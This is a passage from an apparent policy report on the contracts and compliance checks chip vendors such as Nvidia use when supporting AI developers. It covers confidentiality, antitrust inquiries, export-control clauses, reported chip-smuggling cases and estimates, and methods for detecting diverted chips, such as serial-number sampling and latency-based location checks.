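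The same wording can also expose the vendor to a legal claim. Nvidia may disclose a customer's secrets when a court or government body orders it to, but nobody orders a vendor to report a suspicious name in a job log. If an engineer finds a military institute's jobs on the cluster and the vendor volunteers this to BIS, the developer could allege a breach of confidence, for which the licence does not cap liability. The developer would probably lose, but the vendor's lawyers might hesitate for weeks before reporting. The agreement should let engineers report what they learn about users, owners, locations and purposes to the vendor's compliance staff, and let the vendor pass it on to export authorities. It need not let them disclose the model's design unless an authority demands it.

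Nvidia's licence lets customers keep the rights in their own products, subject to Nvidia's rights in the software inside them. That leaves it largely unclear who owns a new kernel that a vendor's engineer and a developer write together. A workable rule is that the developer owns changes to its model and training code, the vendor owns changes to its libraries, and each may use joint work without paying the other. The developer should also check whether it can run the joint work on a rival's chips. Nvidia licenses some software only for its own platforms, so a kernel containing that software would tie the developer to Nvidia.

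Access to the developer's systems is the riskiest part of the job, because a trained model is a file that an intruder can copy. Nvidia's licence makes customers responsible for their own log-ins but sets no specific rules for a visiting engineer. The vendor should accept an account that belongs to one named person, opens only the code and logs the task needs, and expires when the task ends, with every session recorded. The engineer should take no copy of the model's weights. If the engineer's laptop is stolen, the vendor should tell the developer within a day, even if its own inquiry is unfinished.

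Export rules can also end support at short notice. Nvidia's licence lets it terminate when it reasonably judges that the law requires this, and it must give written notice but no minimum period is stated. The customer must then stop using the software but still owes the outstanding subscription payments, because only an uncured breach by Nvidia releases it from them. A fairer agreement would require the vendor to give as much notice as the law allows, refund the months it cannot serve, and hand over the engineer's notes where that is still lawful. The vendor should not promise that support will last, because a contract cannot authorise what BIS forbids.

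### Supporting rivals and rationing chips

Chip vendors routinely help laboratories that compete with one another. Nvidia is a shareholder in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and its own Nemotron models compete to some extent with those of the developers it advises. It also reserves the right, in the terms for its developer websites, to build products that compete with its users' products. An ordinary commercial contract creates no duty of loyalty like the one a lawyer owes a client. Unless the agreement adds further protection, a developer can rely only on the confidentiality clause and trade secret law.

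Suppose an engineer spends March at one laboratory learning how it distributes a mixture-of-experts model across servers. In April, a rival asks the same engineer why its servers keep waiting for one another. The engineer could reveal the first laboratory's method from memory, without copying any files. Assigning each engineer permanently to one customer would prevent this, but it would also waste the experience that makes them useful.

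An engineer who fixes a problem for one laboratory should share the fix with other customers only if they can explain it without revealing how that laboratory designed its model. A fix for a bug in a communication library, for example, should go to every customer. For the few engineers who learn a frontier model's design in detail, a break of several months before they work for a direct competitor is an extra precaution that imposes little burden.

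Rationing creates a conflict of interest even if no secrets leak. In a hypothetical case, a vendor has 10,000 chips left this quarter, two laboratories each want all of them at $30,000 per chip, and the vendor owns 2% of one laboratory. The sale brings in $300 million either way. If the chips would raise the part-owned laboratory's value by $500 million, choosing that laboratory gains the vendor another $10 million. That is small compared with the sale, but it is the only financial difference between the two buyers, so it would determine who gets the chips.

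The vendor can remove most of this temptation by fixing an allocation rule in advance, based for example on the order date and whether the data centre is ready, and by keeping its investment staff out of the decision. Those staff should not see the support files either, because an investor in a rival laboratory would want to know about the developer's technical troubles. Only the compliance staff need both the investment files and the support files.

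### What competition authorities have examined

Regulators have asked about nearly all of this. NVIDIA told investors in 2025 that authorities in the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, China and South Korea had sent it broad requests for information, including about how it allocates supply and its investments in foundation model developers.

The US Justice Department's questions about Nvidia come closest to the problem of support. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report from October 2026, describes questions about the company's investments, its sales practices and whether it has put pressure on customers. Officials explored whether Nvidia unfairly offered more AI chips to customers that also bought its networking equipment and processors from Groq, a chip start-up whose technology it licensed in 2025.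 The concern is that a company could use customers' dependence on one product to win their business in a market where they have other options.

Kitson (2026), in *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation*, puts the Groq deal at $17 billion and reports that officials are examining whether its terms were designed to get around antitrust rules. Officials have also asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia control a basic distribution channel for AI. An antitrust investigation of Nvidia was still open on 12 November, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens*. These accounts rely on unnamed officials and other sources, and an investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing.

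*France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July that the French authority had almost finished a long investigation of Nvidia. The European Commission had been asking companies how to define the products in a data centre, according to The Capitol Forum's *EU Nvidia Scrutiny Intensifies with New Questions on Data Center Components* (2026). An authority usually has to define a market before it can find that a company dominates it. Investor.bg's *Антимонополните органи на ЕС проучват „цялата“ AI дейност на Big Tech* reported in March that officials were looking at Nvidia's dominance in GPUs, but described a formal EU case only as a future possibility.

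China's case concerns a condition its regulators set when Nvidia bought the networking company Mellanox. Nvidia had to give competitors information about new Mellanox products within 90 days of receiving the products itself. In December 2024 the regulators began investigating whether Nvidia had broken that condition, as Engadget's *Chinese regulators are investigating NVIDIA for potential antitrust violations* reported. In September 2025 they announced a preliminary finding that it had violated the conditions of the approval. The trade dispute with Washington makes it hard to know how much weight that finding deserves.

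Western authorities appear to have made no finding against Nvidia on these points by late 2026. The closest precedent is a January 2025 US Federal Trade Commission staff report on the partnerships of Microsoft, Amazon and Google with OpenAI and Anthropic. The staff concluded that such a partnership could give the cloud company sensitive technical and business information that others cannot get, and could make switching providers more expensive for the developer. A chip vendor that puts both engineers and money into a developer is in much the same position.

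### What the vendor may ask in return

Nvidia already requires its customers to follow the EAR, not to export to known military or military-intelligence users without any required licence, and to hold their own end users to terms at least as protective as Nvidia's, a promise lawyers call a *flow-down*. Under its AI product terms, customers must also report suspected misuse of the software to Nvidia in writing. AMD bars users of its Developer Cloud from running a service for third parties on it. AMD also bars them from using the cloud to design military or mass surveillance systems, a ban that goes well beyond section 744.6 of the EAR.

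These promises mostly don't cover the developer's own model. Nvidia's flow-down applies to products that include its software, and a model trained on its chips usually includes none. The export promise covers "any products or technology", which a developer could read as only Nvidia's. A vendor that tunes a training run should therefore name the model in the contract. The developer should promise not to train it for an undisclosed client, and not to supply it to or adapt it for a weapons programme or a military intelligence service. Even a developer that publishes its weights can promise not to customise the model for such a user.

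The agreement can realistically pass obligations down one level, such as to a cloud company's tenants or a laboratory's business customers. A vendor that requires a five-person start-up to police its customers' customers will get signatures but no information about those customers.

Nvidia's audit right seems to be mainly for recovering unpaid fees. It allows one audit a year, or more after a violation, which is too slow for checking a suspicious tenant. A vendor should also require written answers to specific questions within days. Nvidia's customers must keep records for three years after the agreement ends, but the EAR generally require exporters to keep records for five years, so a vendor should ask for five too. An auditor needs to see who the model's users are, who owns them and how many chips they have, but does not need the weights or users' prompts.

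Servicing chips involved in a violation can be unlawful, so the vendor needs the right to withdraw its engineer as soon as a serious doubt arises, without giving the developer 30 days to fix the problem. Withdrawing an engineer delays the developer by a few days, but cutting off the developer's software could ruin a training run because someone misread a log. The vendor should therefore cut off software only when it has evidence of a violation and a senior person has approved.

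### Standards outside export law

| Standard | What it asks of a company in the vendor's position | Does it bind a chip vendor? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) | Avoid contributing to abuses, and use its influence when its products are linked to a customer's abuses | No |
| OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, updated in 2023 | Similar checks, which now expressly cover the sale and use of technology | No, but people can complain to a government office, which may mediate and publish its view |
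| EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, as narrowed in 2026 | Find and address abuses in its own operations and supply chain | Yes for the largest vendors, from July 2029, but hardly as to what customers do |
| EU AI Act, Article 25(4) | Agree in writing on the information and help it will give the maker of a high-risk AI system | Yes, if its tool, service or component goes into such a system |
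| Proposals that suppliers of computing power check developers | Identify customers that train the most capable models, and in some versions report them | No |

The UN Principles distinguish a company whose products are linked to an abuse from one that contributes to it. A vendor whose chips reach a repressive police force through a distributor is linked, and should use whatever influence it has to prevent or reduce the abuse. If its engineer tunes the force's face-recognition model knowing its purpose, the vendor is probably contributing and should stop. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US corporate human rights index Nvidia Aug 2025* (2025) reports that Nvidia endorses the Principles, but found no evidence that the company publicly supports making human rights checks compulsory. Nvidia's licence requires customers to use its software in line with Nvidia's human rights policy,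 so the contract binds the customer to the policy but not Nvidia. Shareholders once asked Nvidia's board to commission an independent report on how the company checks its customers, and PRI's *Customer Due Diligence at NVIDIA CORPORATION* lists the proposal as withdrawn.

The EU directive applies to non-European companies with more than €1.5 billion of annual turnover in the EU, which probably includes Nvidia. The directive's duties mainly concern suppliers. Downstream, they cover only businesses that distribute, transport or store products for the company, and they exclude even those businesses when the product is export-controlled and a government has authorised its export. Nvidia would therefore have to examine the factories and mines in its supply chain more than the developers it supports.

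Article 25(4) of the AI Act is the only one of these rules that requires a particular clause in a support agreement. It covers suppliers to the makers of high-risk AI systems, which include software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. The vendor must give the maker what it needs to comply, such as a record of how lower-precision arithmetic changed the model's results, but has no duty to check the maker. The Act's preamble mentions suppliers that help with model training, so an engineer's work tuning a hiring tool may well be covered, while a chip that the tool's maker rents in a distant data centre probably is not. Free, open-source tools are exempt. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules beyond their original date of August 2026, so a vendor should confirm when they apply.

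### Whether to ask what the model can do

A model can be dangerous regardless of who holds it, for example by giving real help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. NVIDIA's terms barely address this risk. *Trustworthy AI* (NVIDIA, 2024) prohibits unlawful uses but only "encourages" customers to take reasonable measures against harm. In its human rights policy, NVIDIA acknowledges that it "cannot vet and restrict all potential future uses" of systems that contain its GPUs. NVIDIA (2024) told a human rights group that it will take "appropriate action" when it discovers that a customer is violating its terms, but it will rarely discover a dangerous capability if it never asks about it.

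Some researchers and governments have wanted suppliers of computing power to find out who their customers are and what they train. In 2023 the policy researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that companies providing large amounts of computing power should identify customers who train frontier models and work with the government on oversight. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report certain large training runs, but it had not adopted the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked one of the orders behind it. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill with similar duties for operators of large computing clusters. These duties would have fallen on data centre operators, so they would have applied to a chip vendor only if it rented out computing power itself.

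Vendors have fair reasons to hesitate before asking a developer for test results. Chip engineers cannot judge a biology test. The vendor, which may hold shares in a rival, would also learn how far an unreleased model has come. And if an injured third party later sued, a worrying result that nobody at the vendor had understood could count against the vendor.

These are good reasons not to make the vendor a judge of safety, but weaker reasons not to ask whether someone competent has judged it. For the largest training runs, the vendor could ask the developer to confirm that it has tested for such dangers, say who outside the project reviewed the tests, and name a person to call if the engineer sees something alarming. The vendor needn't ask for the test results.

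The EU AI Act supplies a usable cut-off, since it presumes that a general-purpose model has especially powerful capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. A vendor can estimate when a customer will reach that threshold by assuming, for example, that the training run achieves 40% of the chips' peak speed.

512 H100s: 10²⁵ ÷ (512 × 9.895 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 49 million seconds ≈ 571 days

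20,000 H100s: 10²⁵ ÷ (20,000 × 9.895 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 1.3 million seconds ≈ 15 days

The Singapore start-up with the speech model would need to train continuously for about 19 months before the question came up. A large laboratory would reach that point in the first month, and will generally have run such tests already.

### Clauses for a start-up and for a laboratory

The clauses below use invented figures, which the parties should adjust.

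| Subject | Small start-up | Large laboratory | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | The vendor gives 40 hours of a named engineer's time over three months, on the faults listed | The vendor keeps a team available for two years and responds within an hour if a large run stops | A run on 10,000 chips at $2 an hour wastes $20,000 for every hour it stands idle |
| Secrets | Everything the engineer sees is confidential, marked or not | The same, and engineers who learn the model's design do not work for listed rivals for six months | The laboratory's closest rivals are probably the vendor's customers too |
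| Joint work | Each side may use it freely | The parties record it in a list, and neither gives it to others for a year | A year's lead is worth a lot to a laboratory, and a start-up has no one to keep the list |
| Access | The engineer works by shared screen and has no account | The engineer uses a monitored account on the laboratory's own machines | A start-up has no security staff to watch an account |
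| Losses | The vendor pays up to $250,000, even if the help was free | The vendor pays up to twice the year's fees | A cap based on fees gives nothing to a customer that pays none |
| Conflicts | The vendor discloses any shares it holds in competitors the start-up names | The same, plus a written rule for allocating chips | Laboratories compete for the same scarce chips, while a start-up's order is rarely big enough to matter |
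| Use | No weapons or military-intelligence work, and no undisclosed clients | The same, and the laboratory checks its business customers and shows the vendor how | A laboratory may have thousands of customers and the staff to check them |
| Checks | Written answers within ten working days | The same, plus a yearly visit by an independent auditor | An audit could cost a start-up more than the help is worth |
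| Dangers | Nothing below 10²⁵ operations | Confirmation of testing and a named contact | Few start-ups train models that large |

Every agreement, whether with a laboratory or a start-up, needs to let the vendor report to export authorities and withdraw its engineer immediately. It also needs to give the developer notice and a refund if the law ends support, and to leave the vendor's liability for leaking the developer's secrets uncapped. A laboratory's lawyers will ask for most of these terms, but a start-up receiving 40 free hours will not hire a lawyer to negotiate them, so the vendor should put them in its standard form.

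The agreement must also state that it overrides the terms the developer has already clicked to accept. Nvidia's software licence excludes additional terms in other documents unless the licence itself provides otherwise, and changing the terms for its developer websites requires a document signed by both sides. If an engineer's manager promises confidentiality in an email and nobody signs anything, the $50 cap may still apply.

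## Detecting diversion after delivery

A customer can sign a support agreement and still divert the chips a month after they arrive. By then the vendor has been paid, the servers may have changed hands twice, and the customer has a strong reason to hide the diversion. The vendor can still detect it, because diverted chips usually leave some trace in the vendor's records, in customs data or in the software that runs on them.

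### Where chips leave the authorised path

Nvidia's chips usually reach a data centre inside a server that another company built, such as Super Micro, an American manufacturer, or its Chinese rival Lenovo. A distributor may take the order, and a cloud company may own the servers and rent them out. Each extra company adds a point at which chips can be diverted.

| Where chips leave | What happens | What the vendor may notice |
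|---|---|---|
| Reseller | A dealer orders for a foreign customer that is not the real buyer | Orders too large for the dealer's business; named end users that never register a server |
| Server maker | Employees help a buyer past their own company's checks | Holds on shipments that end without any new facts; the same people arranging both sales and audits |
| Shell buyer | A company orders servers for data centres it does not have | Too little power and floor space; servers that stay in boxes |
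| Transit country | Servers arrive lawfully and then go on to China | Chips that never come online where the vendor sent them; customs records that disagree |

Customs records can show a vendor which countries to check for diversion, but not which customers to suspect. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, for instance when two countries record goods shipped through Hong Kong differently. A gap of more than $3 billion is still a good reason to visit Malaysian customers first.

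Some restricted Nvidia chips reach China in small lots, with little attempt to hide them. Chinese universities and research institutes buy them as part of large equipment contracts with local suppliers, and the purchases appear in public records. C4ADS, a non-profit that gets most of its money from the US government, traced 56 such chips, worth $1.7 million, over about six months to January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. This is a small number, and C4ADS (2026) warns that its findings almost certainly understate the problem. But a vendor with one Chinese-speaking analyst could read the same records and ask its distributors how the chips got there.

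### What prosecutors have proved so far

Press accounts of the Texas case often combine what defendants have admitted with what prosecutors only allege. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, according to court documents. Prosecutors accuse someone else, Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, of relabelling Nvidia's products with a fake company's name.

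The Wire China describes court documents about one of Hsu's orders. In January 2025 a company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same sum as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 boards carrying 2,400 GPUs. Lenovo could not see Hsu's bank account, but it could have asked where Hao Global's customer would find roughly three megawatts of power to run them.

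The Super Micro case is much larger. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and director of the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that they got a South-East Asian company to order $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Many of the servers then allegedly went to China in unmarked boxes. Prosecutors put a figure on the diversion only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when they say servers worth at least $510 million went to China, though headlines tend to treat the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled.

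Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious and, as the orders grew, held shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data centre space. The auditors who visited allegedly saw thousands of non-working replicas in place of the real servers. The defendants allegedly used some of the same replicas to try to fool Commerce Department inspectors in December 2025.

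The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls. His plea is strong evidence of a scheme, but it does not establish what Liaw or Chang did. Liaw has not pleaded guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. Super Micro is not a defendant, and it said in August that an independent review had found that its current senior managers did not know about the scheme.

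Nvidia's part in the case depends on what it could have noticed about the buyer. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, citing Bloomberg, identifies the buyer as OBON, a company in Bangkok. US officials say Nvidia should have seen that OBON lacked the 100 megawatts of data centre space its servers needed. That figure is plausible, since Epoch AI puts the order at about 80,000 chips, or 10,000 eight-chip servers, which would draw 100 megawatts at 10 kilowatts each. All of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of working AI data centres. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is "an opportunity for America", and that having servers helps a young company raise money for buildings. That may hold for a first order, but it is a poor explanation for buying billions of dollars' worth of servers without the data centre space to run them. A vendor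 can test a growth plan by shipping the second batch only when the first is running.

Two later cases are still only accusations. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, over more than $300 million in servers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), prosecutors say he told manufacturers that the customers were in Malaysia and Singapore. In Taiwan, prosecutors accuse nine people of arranging the unauthorised export of 130 servers, 74 of which reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* links the nine to companies including Nvidia and Super Micro.

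### How many chips have reached China

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so researchers estimate the number from court cases, press reports and market rumors. Three groups have published estimates with ranges: the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the newsletter ChinaTalk, and Epoch AI. The most complete is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which also compares the other two. It measures chips in *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power.

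| Estimate | Period | Middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI made two estimates and blended them. For the first, it added up every public allegation of diverted or missing chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced the total for allegations that may be false and raised it for smuggling that nobody has caught. In simplified form,

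smuggled chips ≈ alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

If allegations covering 150,000 H100-equivalents are true and a quarter of all smuggling comes to light, the real total is 600,000. If a tenth comes to light, the total is 1.5 million, and if four-fifths does, it is under 190,000. Epoch AI's middle value for this share is about a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Those are loose comparisons, and the share matters more to the result than any other number in the calculation. The alleged total also depends heavily on two cases, since Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about 250,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's table of diversion cases.

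The second estimate starts from the black market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This method gave about 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the first.

The estimates in the table are not independent, so their agreement is only weak confirmation. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for the resale half of its estimate. Some of the CNAS evidence is also thin. CNAS (2025) found 132 Chinese online listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but it called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

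SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated in November 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China. It did not publish the number of chips, but at 10 kilowatts a server, 1.5 gigawatts would be 150,000 servers, or 1.2 million H100s. This is higher than Epoch AI's figure partly because it covers most of another year, but outsiders cannot check the rest of the difference.

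Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and told Tom's Hardware that the diversion in recent court cases comes to less than 0.5% of its products (*Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*). Court cases cover only the smuggling that prosecutors have found and charged. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips provide about 3% of the world's AI computing power. That is still a small share of Nvidia's business, but it is about a third of China's AI computing power, and export controls exist to limit China's share.

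### Megaspeed from 2023 to 2026

Megaspeed grew out of a Chinese gaming business and became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Megaspeed starts up and joins Nvidia's cloud partner programme |
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation into possible export violations |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
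| June 2025 | Commerce agents and Singapore officials check a site and interview Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive; Nvidia puts the company on its internal no-sell list |
| November 2025 | Jensen Huang says publicly that Nvidia has found no diversion to China |
| 17 November 2026 | Commerce and the Justice Department publish an account of the case, which Justice now leads as a criminal investigation |
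| 23 November 2026 | BIS puts Megaspeed, five related companies and Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, on the Entity List |

The two departments' account, which MeriTalk summarises, supplies most of the official dates. The criminal investigation was still open in early December 2026.

The main public evidence against Megaspeed is that it imported more Nvidia GPUs than Nvidia has counted at its sites. Bloomberg found that the company had imported at least 136,000 by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000, or 37%, unaccounted for. Some could have been in boxes, in transit or in buildings that Nvidia had not visited. Epoch AI allows that none of them may have reached China.

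BIS can add companies it considers a national security risk to the Entity List without proving that they smuggled anything, so its decision does not settle the question either. Megaspeed says that it obeys US export law and has hired an American law firm to make a full inventory of its GPUs, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Checking the serial numbers in that inventory against Nvidia's shipping records could clear the company or show which GPUs went missing. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that Apex's listing is a mistake, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Singapore investigated Alice Huang over suspected false declarations about server purchases but found too little evidence of those offences.

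Seventeen months passed between Nvidia's no-sell listing and the government's. A vendor's no-sell list is private, so it stops only the vendor's own sales. Epoch AI notes that Megaspeed reportedly also bought from Aivres, a server maker. When a vendor stops selling to a customer for fear of diversion, it should tell the server makers that use its chips, and BIS, on the same day.

Chris McGuire, the former US official who criticised the H200 approvals, thinks even the Entity List action has little force. HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) reports that he complained that BIS did not apply the rule that brings many foreign-made products under American control, which matters because Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. He is probably too pessimistic, because all seven companies are based in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand, and the November licence requirement for those countries already covers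 such chips.

### What Jensen Huang told the Senate

On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China. Outlook India's *'Our Chips Are Being Smuggled'* quotes him as saying it happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". He said Nvidia had no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips and was still investigating.

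He also disclosed that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's inspections. He explained that servers often sit in boxes for weeks or months before anyone installs them, and that Nvidia came to think Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on the no-sell list, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*.

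Huang told Bloomberg in November 2025 that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, read his words back to him and accused him of lying. Huang answered that, based on the investigations Nvidia had done by then, it did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips. He could not recall when he had learnt of the no-sell listing, which was five months old when he gave the interview.

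If Huang was speaking of Nvidia's chips in general, he was wrong, because Hsu's smuggling had already taken place, ending six months earlier. He may not have known, since the court documents appear to have become public only that December. If he meant Megaspeed, the statement may have been literally true but misleading. Inspectors who could not open the boxes would not have found diversion, yet the public would have understood him to mean that they had looked. Nvidia could have told officials much more, without accusing anyone, by saying that it had seen about 86,000 chips and could not account for the rest.

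### Visits and serial numbers

Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify where they will use them and to accept inspections. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that Nvidia and Super Micro often leave these checks to local sales staff, who earn more when customers buy more. Inspectors should report to the compliance department and should not have sold anything to a company they inspect.

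The inspector does not need to see every server. If a share f of the servers is missing and the vendor picks n serial numbers at random, the chance that all n turn out to be there is about

(1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose 37% of a customer's servers are missing, the size of the gap at Megaspeed. If the vendor picks ten serial numbers at random, the chance of finding all ten servers is 0.63¹⁰, or about 1%. Nvidia therefore did not need to inspect every box, as long as it could choose ten and have them opened. Smaller losses are harder to find. With 5% missing, ten checks would miss the loss 60% of the time, and the vendor would need 59 checks to bring that chance below 5%.

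The formula assumes that the vendor chooses the numbers and that each server is what its label claims. The Super Micro defendants allegedly violated the second assumption by using replicas with the right stickers. An inspector can detect replicas by having the chosen servers switched on, because recent Nvidia chips contain a secret key that can be used to verify their identity, and replicas do not. The visit should also cover all of a customer's sites within a day or two, so that the customer cannot show the same machines twice.

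Even a good inspection shows only where the chips were that day. One of the smuggling cases Epoch AI counts involved a $120 million order, large enough to require an on-site inspection by Nvidia's staff. Nvidia's recent promise to keep checking sites after delivery is more useful than a single inspection at installation, because a customer that has passed one inspection may otherwise not expect another.

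### Software that reports location

Software can check chips between visits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia introduced its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. The tool covers about 100,000 GPUs, fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. Nvidia says that tens of millions of its GPUs are in service in approved countries, so the tool covers at most about half of one percent of them.

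Software can check a chip's location by timing a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a request, and the chip signs its reply with its secret key so that no other machine can reply for it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres from the server for each millisecond of the round trip.

Greatest possible distance ≈ 100 km × round trip in milliseconds

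If a chip delivered to Kuala Lumpur answers a server in Singapore within 8 milliseconds, it must be within 800 kilometres of Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a chip there could not reply in less than 26 milliseconds. A slow answer does not show that the chip has been moved, because a bad connection also causes delay. The method also works badly near a border, since a chip that answers a server in Hanoi within 8 milliseconds could be in southern China.

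A smuggler can stop chips from reporting by keeping them off the internet. Honest customers' chips also don't report while they sit in boxes, and some banks and governments never connect their machines to outside networks. The vendor should therefore agree with each customer on a date by which the chips will first report, and visit if they don't. A smuggler would then have to explain why the chips hadn't reported. Huang said in his written statement that he had come to see that no company could stop smuggling alone. BIS could help when chips don't report, because its officers can arrange inspections with foreign governments.

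Ordinary monitoring software can expose diverted chips by accident. Lava, an outside security firm from Israel, found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips inside the network of state-owned China Telecom because Nvidia's tool for monitoring server health was visible from outside. Lava could not tell where in the network the chips were.

### When the user of a diverted chip asks for help

Large clusters need frequent repairs, so their operators regularly contact support staff. Suppose 3% of GPUs need a repair each year, an invented but modest rate. A customer with 10,000 chips would then need about 300 repairs a year, or six a week. If neither the vendor nor the server maker has received a request from that customer in three months, the chips are probably still in boxes or at another location. The vendor has to ask the server maker because many customers send their repairs there.

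A support request can reveal more than the absence of one, because a crash report usually carries the chip's serial number, and the vendor can look up whom it sold that chip to. Suppose a company in Shenzhen asks for help with a server that the vendor shipped to Johor with 60 others. The support engineer should leave the server unfixed, keep the report and pass it to compliance. All 61 servers are now in doubt, and the vendor can ask its customer in Johor to show that it still has the other 60. People do resell servers lawfully, so a mismatch between the buyer and the company asking for help is, on its own, a reason to ask where the machine came from.

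Once the vendor knows of a violation, it has to refuse support, but refusal is a weak punishment. Nvidia argued in 2025 that smuggled chips were a bad investment because it services only authorised products, but buyers evidently disagree. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and buyers pay this knowing they will get no help. Anyone can download CUDA and its manuals. DeepSeek wrote its own training software, and other Chinese laboratories have engineers who can do the same.

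Refusing support hurts more when the customer needs something that isn't publicly available, such as spare parts or an engineer's help with a new system of 72 linked chips that few people outside Nvidia have repaired. It hardly hurts a university with eight H100s. A vendor could go further and block its software from running on chips it has listed as stolen or diverted. That would be a real sanction, but honest customers would then depend on the vendor not to list their chips by mistake or under political pressure.

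A vendor that refuses support too visibly also loses one of its few sources of information, because buyers of smuggled chips stop asking for help once they know that a request will expose them. The vendor should not pretend to help in order to collect evidence, but it can ask for the serial number at the start of every request, as many manufacturers do.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering making location checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and House members from both parties introduced a companion bill. In its original form, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that, before export, advanced chips be equipped with some means of verifying their location. Exporters would have to tell BIS promptly if they learnt that a chip had been moved or tampered with. The Korea Times reported after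 Huang's testimony that lawmakers from both parties wanted to act on chip controls before the end of 2026. Like the Remote Access Security Act, the bill will lapse in January unless enacted.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that built-in controls would give hackers a way in. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device for telephones that the US government could unlock and that researchers soon found to be flawed. The comparison fits a remote off switch, since whoever stole the key could stop hospitals and banks, but it fits a location check much less well. The Clipper chip was designed to let an outsider read private calls, whereas a chip can sign a reply to a timed question without revealing any data or accepting any command. Some risk remains in the software that sends the replies, as the exposed monitoring tool at China Telecom shows. The vendor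 can reduce that risk by publishing the code and collecting only the chip's identity and the timing.

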